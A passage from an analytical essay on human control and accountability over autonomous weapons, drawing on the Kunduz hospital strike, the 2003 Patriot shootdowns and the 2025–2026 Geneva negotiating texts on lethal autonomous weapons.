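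An investigation depends on somebody reporting the strike. An aircrew may suspect that it has hit the wrong building, but the operators of a munition that has lost its communications link may not know that it has hit anything. An army that uses such weapons therefore needs to investigate every unexplained loss of a munition instead of waiting for a complaint. It also has to address the fear of punishment, which can discourage people from reporting. Air accident investigators generally keep the search for causes separate from the assignment of blame so that crews will speak openly. An army could do the same, but it would need a second inquiry to decide on discipline.

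Investigators also need records, and for our munition the easiest to keep are those made before launch. These include the software version, the target profile, the recognition threshold, the boundaries, the order and the information the commander had. The army has to preserve that information as it stood at the time, because correcting the database afterwards would hide the mistake.

Records of the flight are much harder to preserve. The munition destroys itself, and jamming may stop it from transmitting data. A toughened recorder might survive, but the enemy might find it first, as Ukrainian experts found the Russian drone's computer at Zaporizhzhia. Encryption would reduce the risk of the enemy reading the data. An army may still prefer to store very little, but it would then lose evidence of its own mistakes.

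If the images survive and the army has kept a copy of the software version it used, investigators can run the images through it again. This can show that the software matched the lorry to a launcher, but not why. To find out why, they could digitally remove the pipes or change the light and see whether the match disappears. Bo warns that some AI methods may make it impossible to prove causation in court. Even then, investigators should be able to reconstruct the commander's part of the decision from the order, the limits and the estimate of civilian harm.

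Investigators should be independent of the people whose decisions they are examining. This is difficult because the officers who best understand a weapon and have access to secret records usually work for the same armed forces.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. It was supporting US special forces and Afghan troops who were fighting the Taliban. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the intended target was a building about 400 metres away that insurgents controlled. The hospital roughly matched the description of that building. The charity had given US officials the correct coordinates, and the hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the aircrew did not have ready access to the list.

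The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. Hospital staff began to alert US officials at about 2:19, and their messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground realised what was happening and stopped the attack at about 2:38. By then the crew had fired 211 shells, according to BuzzFeed News' *No Criminal Charges For U.S. Military Members In Deadly Afghanistan Hospital Bombing*. The military's investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. Doctors Without Borders later put the number of dead at 42. Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016) listed them as 24 patients, 14 staff members and four caretakers.

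No autonomous weapon was involved. People chose the building, aimed the guns and could have stopped at any moment. In Wood's terms, the crew controlled the weapon but not the outcome. Like the pilot over the clinic, the people involved lacked accurate information, and the command took 19 minutes after receiving a warning to order a stop.

The investigation was thorough in many respects. Investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses, visited the site and collected over 3,000 pages of documents, according to CENTCOM (2016). They attributed the strike to human errors, made worse by process and equipment failures, and found that nobody on the ground or in the aircraft knew the target was a hospital. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But the investigation found no war crime,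 a label that CENTCOM described as "typically reserved for intentional acts". If recklessness had been enough for a war crime, investigators would have had to ask more directly whether anyone had knowingly taken an unjustified risk.

Sixteen service members, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary action over the strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan. The measures included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining, and five people had to leave Afghanistan. *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* (Eckel, 2016) reports that no one was court-martialled. Senior commanders thought administrative measures were appropriate because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed, and CENTCOM noted that a reprimand can damage an officer's career. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the punishments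 an "insult to the dead" (*Strike on Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan*, Bangor Daily News, 2016).

Roff and Moyes's standard, that sanctions should match both the wrongdoing and the harm, does not settle this dispute, because at Kunduz a sanction that matched the wrongdoing would be lighter than one that matched the harm. If nobody knew the building was a hospital, the individual errors may have been fairly ordinary, but together they killed dozens of people.

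The inquiry's independence was also limited. The three generals who led it came from outside Afghanistan, but Campbell commanded the forces under investigation, ordered the inquiry, approved its report and decided many of the sanctions. Eckel reported that the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent investigation. Doctors Without Borders (2016) received a two-hour briefing and could read the report only on the day the military published it.

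There was still some accountability. The public learned a good deal about what had happened, some people lost their posts, and the US military made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. But there was no criminal trial, for much the same reason that there would probably be none for our munition. An accountability gap can therefore arise even when a human crew fires every shot. An autonomous weapon could widen this gap by removing the witnesses who can explain what they thought they were shooting at.

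### Is accountability part of control?

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the Geneva group in March, argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Kunduz is compatible with this, since it shows only that control does not guarantee accountability. Horowitz and Scharre treat accountability as a result of control, but Roff and Moyes list it as one of control's elements. If control and accountability each require the other, it is hard to see how an army could establish either.

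Roff and Moyes separate punishment from the expectation of punishment, which explains how accountability after an attack can influence the attack itself. A reprimand comes too late to change where a gunship fired, but a crew that expects to be reprimanded for a mistake has a reason to check the coordinates again before firing.

The expectation of punishment, rather than the punishment itself, makes officers more careful during an attack. If an army secretly decides never to punish anyone for a wrongful strike, but its officers still believe that it will, they will be as careful as before, at least until they notice that nothing ever happens to anyone. If officers are sure they will never face punishment and a court tries them ten years later, the trial may give the victims justice, but it did nothing to make the original attack more careful. Officers won't expect punishment for long, though,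 without some real investigations and penalties.

A conscientious commander with good information and a reliable weapon would have control over an attack even without expecting to be held accountable for it. But an army cannot assume that all its commanders are conscientious, or that contractors will report faults that might cost them a sale. Accountability is therefore best understood as part of an institution's control over its people, and only indirectly as part of a person's control over a weapon. If so, Horowitz and Scharre are right about the individual operator, and Roff and Moyes about the whole system.

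The expectation of blame can also do harm if it falls on the wrong person. An operator who expects to be blamed for a software fault has a reason to hide it, or to refuse even lawful strikes, while the people who could correct the fault have little reason to fear being blamed.

### Accountability while the war continues

Accountability cannot wait for peace, although Roff and Moyes's label "post bellum" could mislead readers into thinking it can. By the end of a war, witnesses may have died or moved away, the army may have overwritten its logs, and copies of the same munition may have repeated a mistake many times. A commander's duty under the Rome Statute to refer crimes for investigation applies even while the war continues, and the Statute sets no time limit for prosecutions. This layer of control can therefore begin within hours of a strike and last for decades.

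After Kunduz, the US military began making changes almost at once. Campbell approved the investigation on 21 November 2015, seven weeks after the attack, and by the end of that month more than 9,000 personnel had completed extra training on the rules for using force. The military also began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages during a flight. American forces continued fighting in Afghanistan for almost six more years.

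## How the three layers shape one another

After Kunduz, the investigation of one strike changed the preparations for later ones. Roff and Moyes wrote in 2016 that each layer of control serves "to shape and to condition the others", but they said little about how. Three layers allow six links, which our launcher-hunting munition can illustrate:

- Design and testing limit what a commander can do. Nobody can recall a munition that has no radio link, or allow for a weakness that the testers never found.
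- Design also limits investigators. If the engineers left out a recorder, an inquiry will never have the images that led the munition to the lorry.
- Commanders limit investigators too, because an inquiry can judge a launch only if the staff kept the order and the information behind it.
- Officers who expect to answer for a launch have a reason to read the test report first.
- Contractors who expect to pay for a hidden fault have a reason to disclose it. The findings of an inquiry should also lead to redesign, retraining and a new weapons review.
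- Crews who notice that the munition dives at lorries can tell the engineers without waiting for an inquiry.

Design choices affect the commander even if nobody thinks about them. In the essay for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco suggests that an operator may react differently to a display giving a 95% chance that a target is hostile than to one giving a 5% chance that it isn't, although the two mean the same. Information from later stages affects design only if somebody sends it back to the designers and somebody else acts on it.

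American weapons programmes make this difficult, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the usual process as an "irreversible waterfall". Officials fix the requirements at the start, and most of the serious evaluation comes just before formal decisions, when there is little time or money left to change the design. Hawley had worked, on and off, for more than 35 years on the Patriot air-defence system, whose record is an example of the links between layers failing.

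### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely.

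The Army used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and was very pleased with the results. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this way of using the system, but he did not persuade the people who developed it and trained its crews. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have needed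 about 61,500 friendly flights without a shootdown to show that the rate was no higher.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The crew signalled the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder, which should have returned a coded reply, but got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, confirms that the crew complied with the rules of engagement, but the inquiry found problems in almost everything around their decision.

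| Problem | Layer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have | Before | The Defense Science Board called for changes to the software and displays |
| The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the cockpit probably could not show | Before | The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a warning for every kind of failure and a check after each take-off |
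| The Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system, with little practice on false alarms | Before | Training now includes similar incidents |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had not loaded one set of identification codes | During | The Defense Science Board called for air-defence systems to share a better picture of the sky |
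| The rules of engagement did not stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft | During | After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire |
| Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions when they set the route home | During | The inquiry recommended closer coordination between planners and operations staff |

Some of these problems began in one layer and caused harm in another. For example, the RAF had a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the aircrew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. The ground crew had checked the transponder before the flight and found it working.

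Commanders reacted to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before anything fired. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so if a launcher returned to "ready" while the system was tracking a supposed missile, the battery would fire immediately.

That happened on 2 April near Karbala, in central Iraq. A battery reported an incoming missile, its headquarters agreed, and a second battery closer to the front detected the same threat. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which found that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system fired, and its missiles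 destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

A precaution taken during hostilities had therefore failed because of a design that predated them. The commanders thought they had put a human decision before each launch, but the person making it either did not know or did not remember what the order would do.

### What the inquiries found and changed

It is still unclear what the radars detected that night. The official summary says the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference produced a false track where there was no missile, and that the Patriot's interceptor, which has its own seeker, then found White's aircraft nearby. Records might have shown which account was right, but none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter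 who had travelled with the unit, reports this failure. Soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. The Defense Science Board also found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of failure.

Much of the danger was known before the war. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the military's main IFF system, which had performed poorly in many exercises. According to an internal Army report cited by Riggs, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never received this information. It could have changed how those units used the weapon.

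The inquiries into the Tornado's loss also differed in emphasis. The American one attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the American side, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". If an inquiry stops at the transponder, British technicians have something to fix, but the people who wrote the Patriot's classification criteria have no reason to change them.

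After White's death, the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This probably protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval, so the decision in effect made Patriot unusable. Luckily, the Iraqis fired no more missiles that it needed to stop.

The longer-term changes were mixed. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question its classifications. But training was little longer than before, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's mentions a new legal review of the weapon. The victims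 in 2003 were friendly aircrew, whom the duty of distinction does not protect, but a system that misclassifies a descending bomber as a missile might also misclassify an airliner.

A similar accident happened more than twenty years later with a different weapon. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser's IFF system had failed several times during the voyage, but the crew on watch did not know it was down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it was supposed to protect.

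The Navy's response included 15 training initiatives and $55 million to address faults in the combat system. The admiral who oversaw the investigation advised sending its report to dozens of units and commands, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The Patriot crews in Kuwait had needed that kind of sharing.

### Can one layer make up for another?

On an additive view of how the layers combine, strength in one layer can compensate for weakness in another, as long as there is enough control in total. On a conjunctive view, every layer must reach some minimum, however strong the others are.

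Suppose we could score preparation, command and accountability from 0 to 1. An additive rule might require a total of at least 1.8, and a conjunctive rule at least 0.5 in each. A weapon that scores 0.95 for preparation, 0.1 for command and 0.8 for accountability would pass the additive rule with 1.85 but fail the conjunctive one. Nobody can measure control like this, but the example shows that the two views differ on whether strong preparation and accountability can make up for weak command.

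Roff and Moyes write that their elements "cumulatively" make up control, which sounds additive, but they also require each element to be "sufficient", which is conjunctive: all of them must be met. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, also lean towards the conjunctive view, since they want people to keep all three roles they derive from the case against autonomous weapons. Trabucco wants control throughout a weapon's life but explicitly does not claim that all stages together amount to meaningful control.

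The Tornado case gives the additive view some support. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, and a short delay probably would have too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. After White's death, a battery about 100 miles to the south received an order to launch at the other F/A-18 in the pair. Riggs's sources say that its officers had more time, waited to check the flight data and did not fire. The crew had the same kind of weapon and the same kind of false alarm, but their care made up for the fault.

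But safeguards can compensate for one another only if their failures are independent, and in the Tornado case the failures were linked. The missing communications equipment left the crew with a poor picture of the sky and may also have made it harder to obtain the identification codes. On the night of White's death, the batteries and their headquarters had all made the same mistake, so their reports seemed to confirm one another.

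Suppose our munition has completed 30,000 desert trials without an error, and a commander sends it over a wet forest. An additive rule might allow this because the testing was so thorough. The conjunctive rule would forbid it because the commander has almost no idea how the munition will behave there. The conjunctive answer seems right, but a defender of the additive view can reasonably reply that desert trials should count for very little in a forest, so the total would also fall below the threshold. If so, nobody can score the testing until they know where the commander intends to use the weapon, which makes the additive view much less simple.

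A poor weapon under close supervision is a harder case for the conjunctive view. Suppose a drone proposes targets and 10 in every 100 are wrong, but an operator with live video, enough time and independent intelligence refuses 95% of the wrong ones. That leaves 0.5 wrongful strikes per 100 proposals. An unsupervised drone that chooses wrongly only once in 100 times would cause twice as many. A rule that set a high minimum for the drone's own accuracy would exclude the safer, supervised arrangement.

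The advantage can disappear if supervision is unreliable. Suppose jamming cuts the link in one attack out of ten and the poor drone then strikes without approval. The expected number of wrongful strikes per 100 proposals rises to (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.45, more than for the better drone. If the poor drone abandons its attack whenever it loses the link, the number falls to 0.45. Close supervision can therefore make up for poor accuracy, but not for a design that attacks when supervision fails.

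A thorough inquiry into the lorry driver's death comes too late to make up for poor testing. Conversely, an army with good weapons and conscientious commanders but no investigations may do well until conditions change and strikes start going wrong, and then nobody finds out why.

The most plausible view is that every layer has a minimum, and that above it stronger control in one layer can compensate for weaker control in another. Before hostilities, the minimum would include knowing the weapon's limits and ensuring that it responds safely when it reaches them. During hostilities, somebody must have current knowledge of the place where the weapon will strike. Afterwards, there must be enough evidence to find the cause of what went wrong, and somebody must have a duty to act on it. Each minimum would depend on the weapon and where an army uses it.

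### Verdiesen's framework

Dividing control by time does not show who exercises it. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, combines three periods with three levels. The technical level covers the weapon itself. The socio-technical level covers the people who work with it and their procedures. The governance level covers the institutions that supervise them. This gives nine places to look for control, which Verdiesen fills with examples from the Dutch armed forces:

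| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A UN or NATO mandate for the mission | The targeting process | An evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement and an assigned area | A forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | A report on each use of a weapon, which goes to prosecutors through the military police |
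| Technical | A setting that determines how freely crews may fire | Guidance that corrects a missile's course | An assessment of the damage |

Verdiesen finds two gaps in control over autonomous weapons. No independent institution monitors how the armed forces use them during deployment, because the military runs the targeting process itself. Humans also lack continuing control over the particular actions that a fully autonomous weapon takes to reach its goal. With both autonomous and ordinary weapons, lessons from the evaluation of one mission often fail to reach the mandate for the next, partly because the UN or NATO writes the mandate and each country conducts its own evaluation.

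Independent oversight during deployment is possible even when a crew has one minute to decide, because overseers can review reports of problems instead of each attack as it happens. In the weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Riggs saw an officer writing daily reports about false missile tracks, and the officer said the reports were going to higher command. An independent body that read such reports could have asked for a change in procedures before a Patriot first fired at a friendly aircraft.

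The framework is better for finding missing controls than for finding bad ones. The Patriot force had rules of engagement, a headquarters to confirm targets, trained crews and data recorders, so most of the nine boxes would have been filled. But the headquarters confirmed a false target and the recorders did not work. An army using the framework would also need to check that each control works and that information passes from one box to the next.

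### The problem of many hands

Spreading control over more people creates more chances to prevent a mistake, but it can also leave nobody answerable for the result, which is known as the problem of many hands. Verdiesen draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which a person must explain their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. When many people contribute to a strike, each may be able to explain their own part well without anyone having to explain the whole.

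The Tornado case comes close to this. The Patriot crew followed its rules, the aircraft's crew set its switches correctly, and British ground staff completed the required checks. A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had confirmed the system performed as designed. If all these people met the standards for their own jobs, the fault lay largely in the standards and how they fitted together. Central Command, which ran the war, reported no charges or discipline.

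After the F/A-18 shootdown, by contrast, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for one individual, the tactical director, who had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Its summary, as quoted in NBC News Clone's rewritten news story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, did find that soldiers had broken the procedures for preparing a launch. White's father blamed the Army rather than the soldiers, saying it had failed to warn pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

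His complaint suggests a partial remedy. Most military jobs come with duties, but the failures in 2003 often involved tasks that no job covered. Someone should have been responsible for telling crews in Kuwait about the false tracks in Jordan, and someone else for confirming that every battery had its identification codes before it went into action. Miller's proposal to give such duties to named officers could cover these handovers too.

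### Secrecy and exports

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some findings secret. An enemy who knew how Patriot recognises a missile could try to build one that it would not recognise. But secrecy can keep information from people who need it. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its classified report. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish a summary of its F/A-18 inquiry, and that summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

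The Navy removed from the *Gettysburg* report the names of those responsible and any penalties they received. A senior officer assured reporters that the Navy had held people accountable, but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Officers on other ships can hardly be deterred by penalties they never hear about, and outsiders cannot judge whether the penalties were adequate. There may be fair reasons to protect the individuals, but the Navy could have published the penalties without the names.

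Allies can overcome some of these barriers. British and American investigators shared evidence openly after the Tornado's loss, and the RAF inquiry acknowledged that its account would have been less accurate without the US Army's help. But the RAF could change only its own aircraft and procedures. For the Patriot, the inquiry recommended sending the Americans its full report and having British liaison officers follow up on the American response.

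Exports weaken these links further. Four other countries supplied 22 of the roughly 60 Patriot units in the Iraq war, so correcting only the American units would have left out more than a third of the force. Those countries were at least fighting on the same side. Suppose instead that one state develops our munition, tests it in a desert and sells it to a second state, which uses it in a forest. The second state discovers that the munition attacks lorries carrying pipes, but keeps the finding secret to avoid embarrassment. The manufacturer then sells the same software to a third state, whose lawyers review it using the original desert trials.

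A sales contract could require buyers to report such errors. The reports might give only the software version, the type of object and the conditions, so that buyers would not have to reveal where or why they attacked. The seller would then have to warn its other customers, some of whom might cancel their orders.

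## Control or judgement: the wording of international and national rules

A sales contract binds only the buyer and the seller. If every state that makes, sells or uses a weapon like our munition is to follow the same rules, governments have to agree on them. For more than a decade they have disagreed even about what to call the human involvement they want to require.

### Three formulas

Campaigners such as Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots ask for "meaningful human control". The version that Roff and Moyes developed requires adequate information, a capacity for timely intervention and a human legal judgement about each attack. A strike could be lawful and still fail to meet this standard.

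The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under Directive 3000.09, weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise such judgement over the use of force. This requirement applies to the design and does not mention individual attacks. US officials told the Geneva group in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

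The Geneva drafts combined the two sides' terms, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2025) described this as a concept related to meaningful human control. However, the drafts required judgement and control as a way to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. If a state could show that it complied by other means, it might argue that it had no further obligation under this wording.

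Suppose a commander sends our munition on a three-hour search without a radio link.

| Formula | What it asks for | Would the launch pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Current information, a judgement about each attack, and a way to intervene | Doubtful, because the information ages and only a timer can intervene |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | A design that lets people exercise judgement | Probably, if senior officials have accepted the limits and the interface |
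| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Enough of both, in the circumstances, to keep the use and its effects lawful | Perhaps over an empty valley, but not over a busy road |

### Roff's case that the first two agree

After the paper with Moyes, Roff wrote another briefing paper for diplomats in December 2016, *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?*, with support from Canada's Department of National Defence. Roff summarises its conclusion in the later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), writing that the two phrases in its title are "essentially saying the same thing".

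Roff's argument starts from the US *Law of War Manual*, which applies the law's duties to persons and not to weapons, as supporters of meaningful human control do. Roff argues that these duties require commanders to do some things and prevent others, and that US military doctrine already has a term for each. Positive control is the assurance that forces will carry out authoritative instructions. Negative control is "the prevention of any unauthorized use". Both depend on authorisation, since a commander with authority to use force may delegate some tasks but not others.

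Positive control fails if our munition does not attack the launcher it was sent to destroy, and negative control fails if it leaves its search area and strikes a village. The strike on the lorry carrying pipes is harder to classify because it depends on what the commander authorised. If the commander authorised attacks only on launchers, the strike was unauthorised and negative control failed. If the commander authorised attacks on anything that matched the target profile, the strike was authorised and negative control did not fail, even though the strike killed the driver.

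Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) summarises the December paper, in which Roff concluded that commanders can make the judgements the law requires only if states seriously limit how they deploy autonomous weapons. Roff also rejected weapons capable of learning as unacceptable, because commanders would have great difficulty knowing their likely effects. The US directive does not ban such weapons and only requires new approval for substantially changed algorithms.

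American diplomats have not treated the phrases as equivalent. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's law of war centre, reports that the United States has consistently opposed both "meaningful human control" and the Geneva formula as fixed requirements. This is only moderate evidence against Roff, since a government may accept an idea and still worry about how others will interpret the words.

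A better objection is that people can have either judgement or control without the other. A commander may realise that a strike has become unlawful but be unable to stop it. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds can stop any of the strikes but doesn't exercise judgement about them. Negative control partly answers the first case, because preventing unauthorised use requires some power over the weapon. Roff's argument therefore works fairly well for the American phrase read together with American doctrine, but a state that adopted the phrase without the doctrine would be promising much less.

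### The draft of December 2025

The Geneva group of experts (GGE on LAWS) worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The last three parts of the 18 December 2025 version correspond roughly to Roff and Moyes's layers, though the text does not use their labels.

| Layer | Part of the draft | Main content | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
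| Before hostilities | IV | Legal reviews, new reviews after significant changes, realistic testing, training, and measures against biased data and automation bias | "Should" throughout |
| During hostilities | III | Bans on certain uses, a responsible chain of command, a means of deactivation or self-destruction, and limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements | Firm for the bans, "should" for the specific measures |
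| After the use of force | V | Individual accountability, suppression of violations, and internal investigation of incidents | Mostly "must" |

The correspondence is loose in places. Part III, on use, also told states not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Part V, on accountability, included understandable interfaces and training. It is unfair to hold operators responsible for a mistake that their interface or training kept them from seeing. Part IV called for human judgement and control "across the lifecycle", which is close to the main idea of the 2016 paper.

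The wording was firmest for the stage after the use of force and weakest for the stage before it, although many of the decisions that determine control are made early. This probably reflects existing law more than anyone's view of what matters. States already have to suppress war crimes, but the duty to review new weapons comes from Additional Protocol I, which the United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not ratified.

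### Reversing the phrase

By June 2026 the draft called for "human judgement and control", and a separate paragraph dealt with context. At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the debates, shows why delegates cared about the order of the words.

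Israel supported the change, arguing that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggests that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon's use lawful. Pakistan objected that if "human" described only judgement, readers might think a machine could control itself. In its view, people set the area, duration and target profile, so control is as human as judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, asked for "human" to apply to both.

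Several delegations disliked the new order but were willing to accept it if the next sentence was strong enough. The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Pakistan thought this let the determination replace the control. A commander who decided in good faith that a launch would be lawful would meet the requirement, whatever power the commander had over the weapon afterwards. Israel, by contrast, said the law does not require a human determination for each use, and wanted the text to specify only that the use must be lawful.

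Ireland proposed that people must also keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires them to make one.

If the commander correctly judges a valley to be empty, and an hour later a bus full of refugees stops beside the launcher, the launch would still satisfy the chair's wording, but Ireland's would require the commander to have some way to act on the news. Norway's reading would probably allow a ship's gun to fire at an incoming missile, because nobody needs to make a new legal judgement in the few seconds before the missile hits. It therefore seems to meet Singapore's objection, but it would rule out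 many long searches by weapons that nobody can recall, and autonomy is most useful against jamming in such searches.

The ICRC took a position between the two. It told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

The report the group adopted on 4 September uses the phrase "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated before the adoption that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

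### What the adopted report kept and dropped

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compared the adopted report with the chair's draft of June 2026 and found that many safeguards had been removed. Most of them had also been in the December draft. At the preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described what remained.

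| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular international humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Deleted |
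| Making, buying or transferring weapons that states cannot use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Number of engagements | States should limit it | Deleted |
| Changes to the mission by the weapon itself | No significant change without human intervention | June version deleted, though a weaker one may remain |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | "Should" | "Must", as each state's own obligations require |
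| Reviews of later modifications | "Should" | Deleted |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure it through testing and training | People must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects |
| Responsibility and accountability | Mostly "must" | Kept, probably with less detail |

Some entries are less certain than others. Turkey's statement shows that on the last day the text used "must" for legal reviews and still included a subparagraph on mission parameters. Hankyoreh 21 lists the June rule on this subject as deleted, so the final wording is probably softer.

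The narrower reference to international law, which the United States proposed, may matter less than it seems. Norway said during the debate that it meant much the same as the earlier wording, since human rights law also applies to some extent in armed conflict. But Pakistan pointed out that the narrower wording could exclude obligations that arise before any war begins.

The deleted ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects caused more disagreement. According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". It argued that the law requires attackers to reasonably estimate harm from the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States considered the clause redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected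 existing law.

Additional Protocol I already bans attacks with weapons whose effects users cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The ban does not mention anticipating those effects, so Israel was right that the draft clause went beyond its wording. But it is hard to see how a commander could limit effects without anticipating them. The law remains the same without the clause, but states lost a shared statement that it applies to a weapon whose effects nobody can forecast, which is the main difficulty with our munition.

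The chair removed the ban on making and transferring unlawful weapons for a different reason. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. The chair left the paragraph for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted the report to address transfers and the risk of diversion. Export rules could have helped the third state in our earlier example, which bought the munition without knowing it was faulty.

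The limit on engagements had broad support, including from Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC. Norway conceded that the draft's phrase "scale of operation" already covered it, but thought an explicit limit would give commanders practical guidance about when a weapon needs new authorisation. Without the limit, the report offers little guidance on Roff and Moyes's question of when one attack ends and another needs its own judgement.

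The deleted clause on modifications would have applied to the retraining of our munition. Without it, each state decides whether retrained software needs a new review.

### "Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable"

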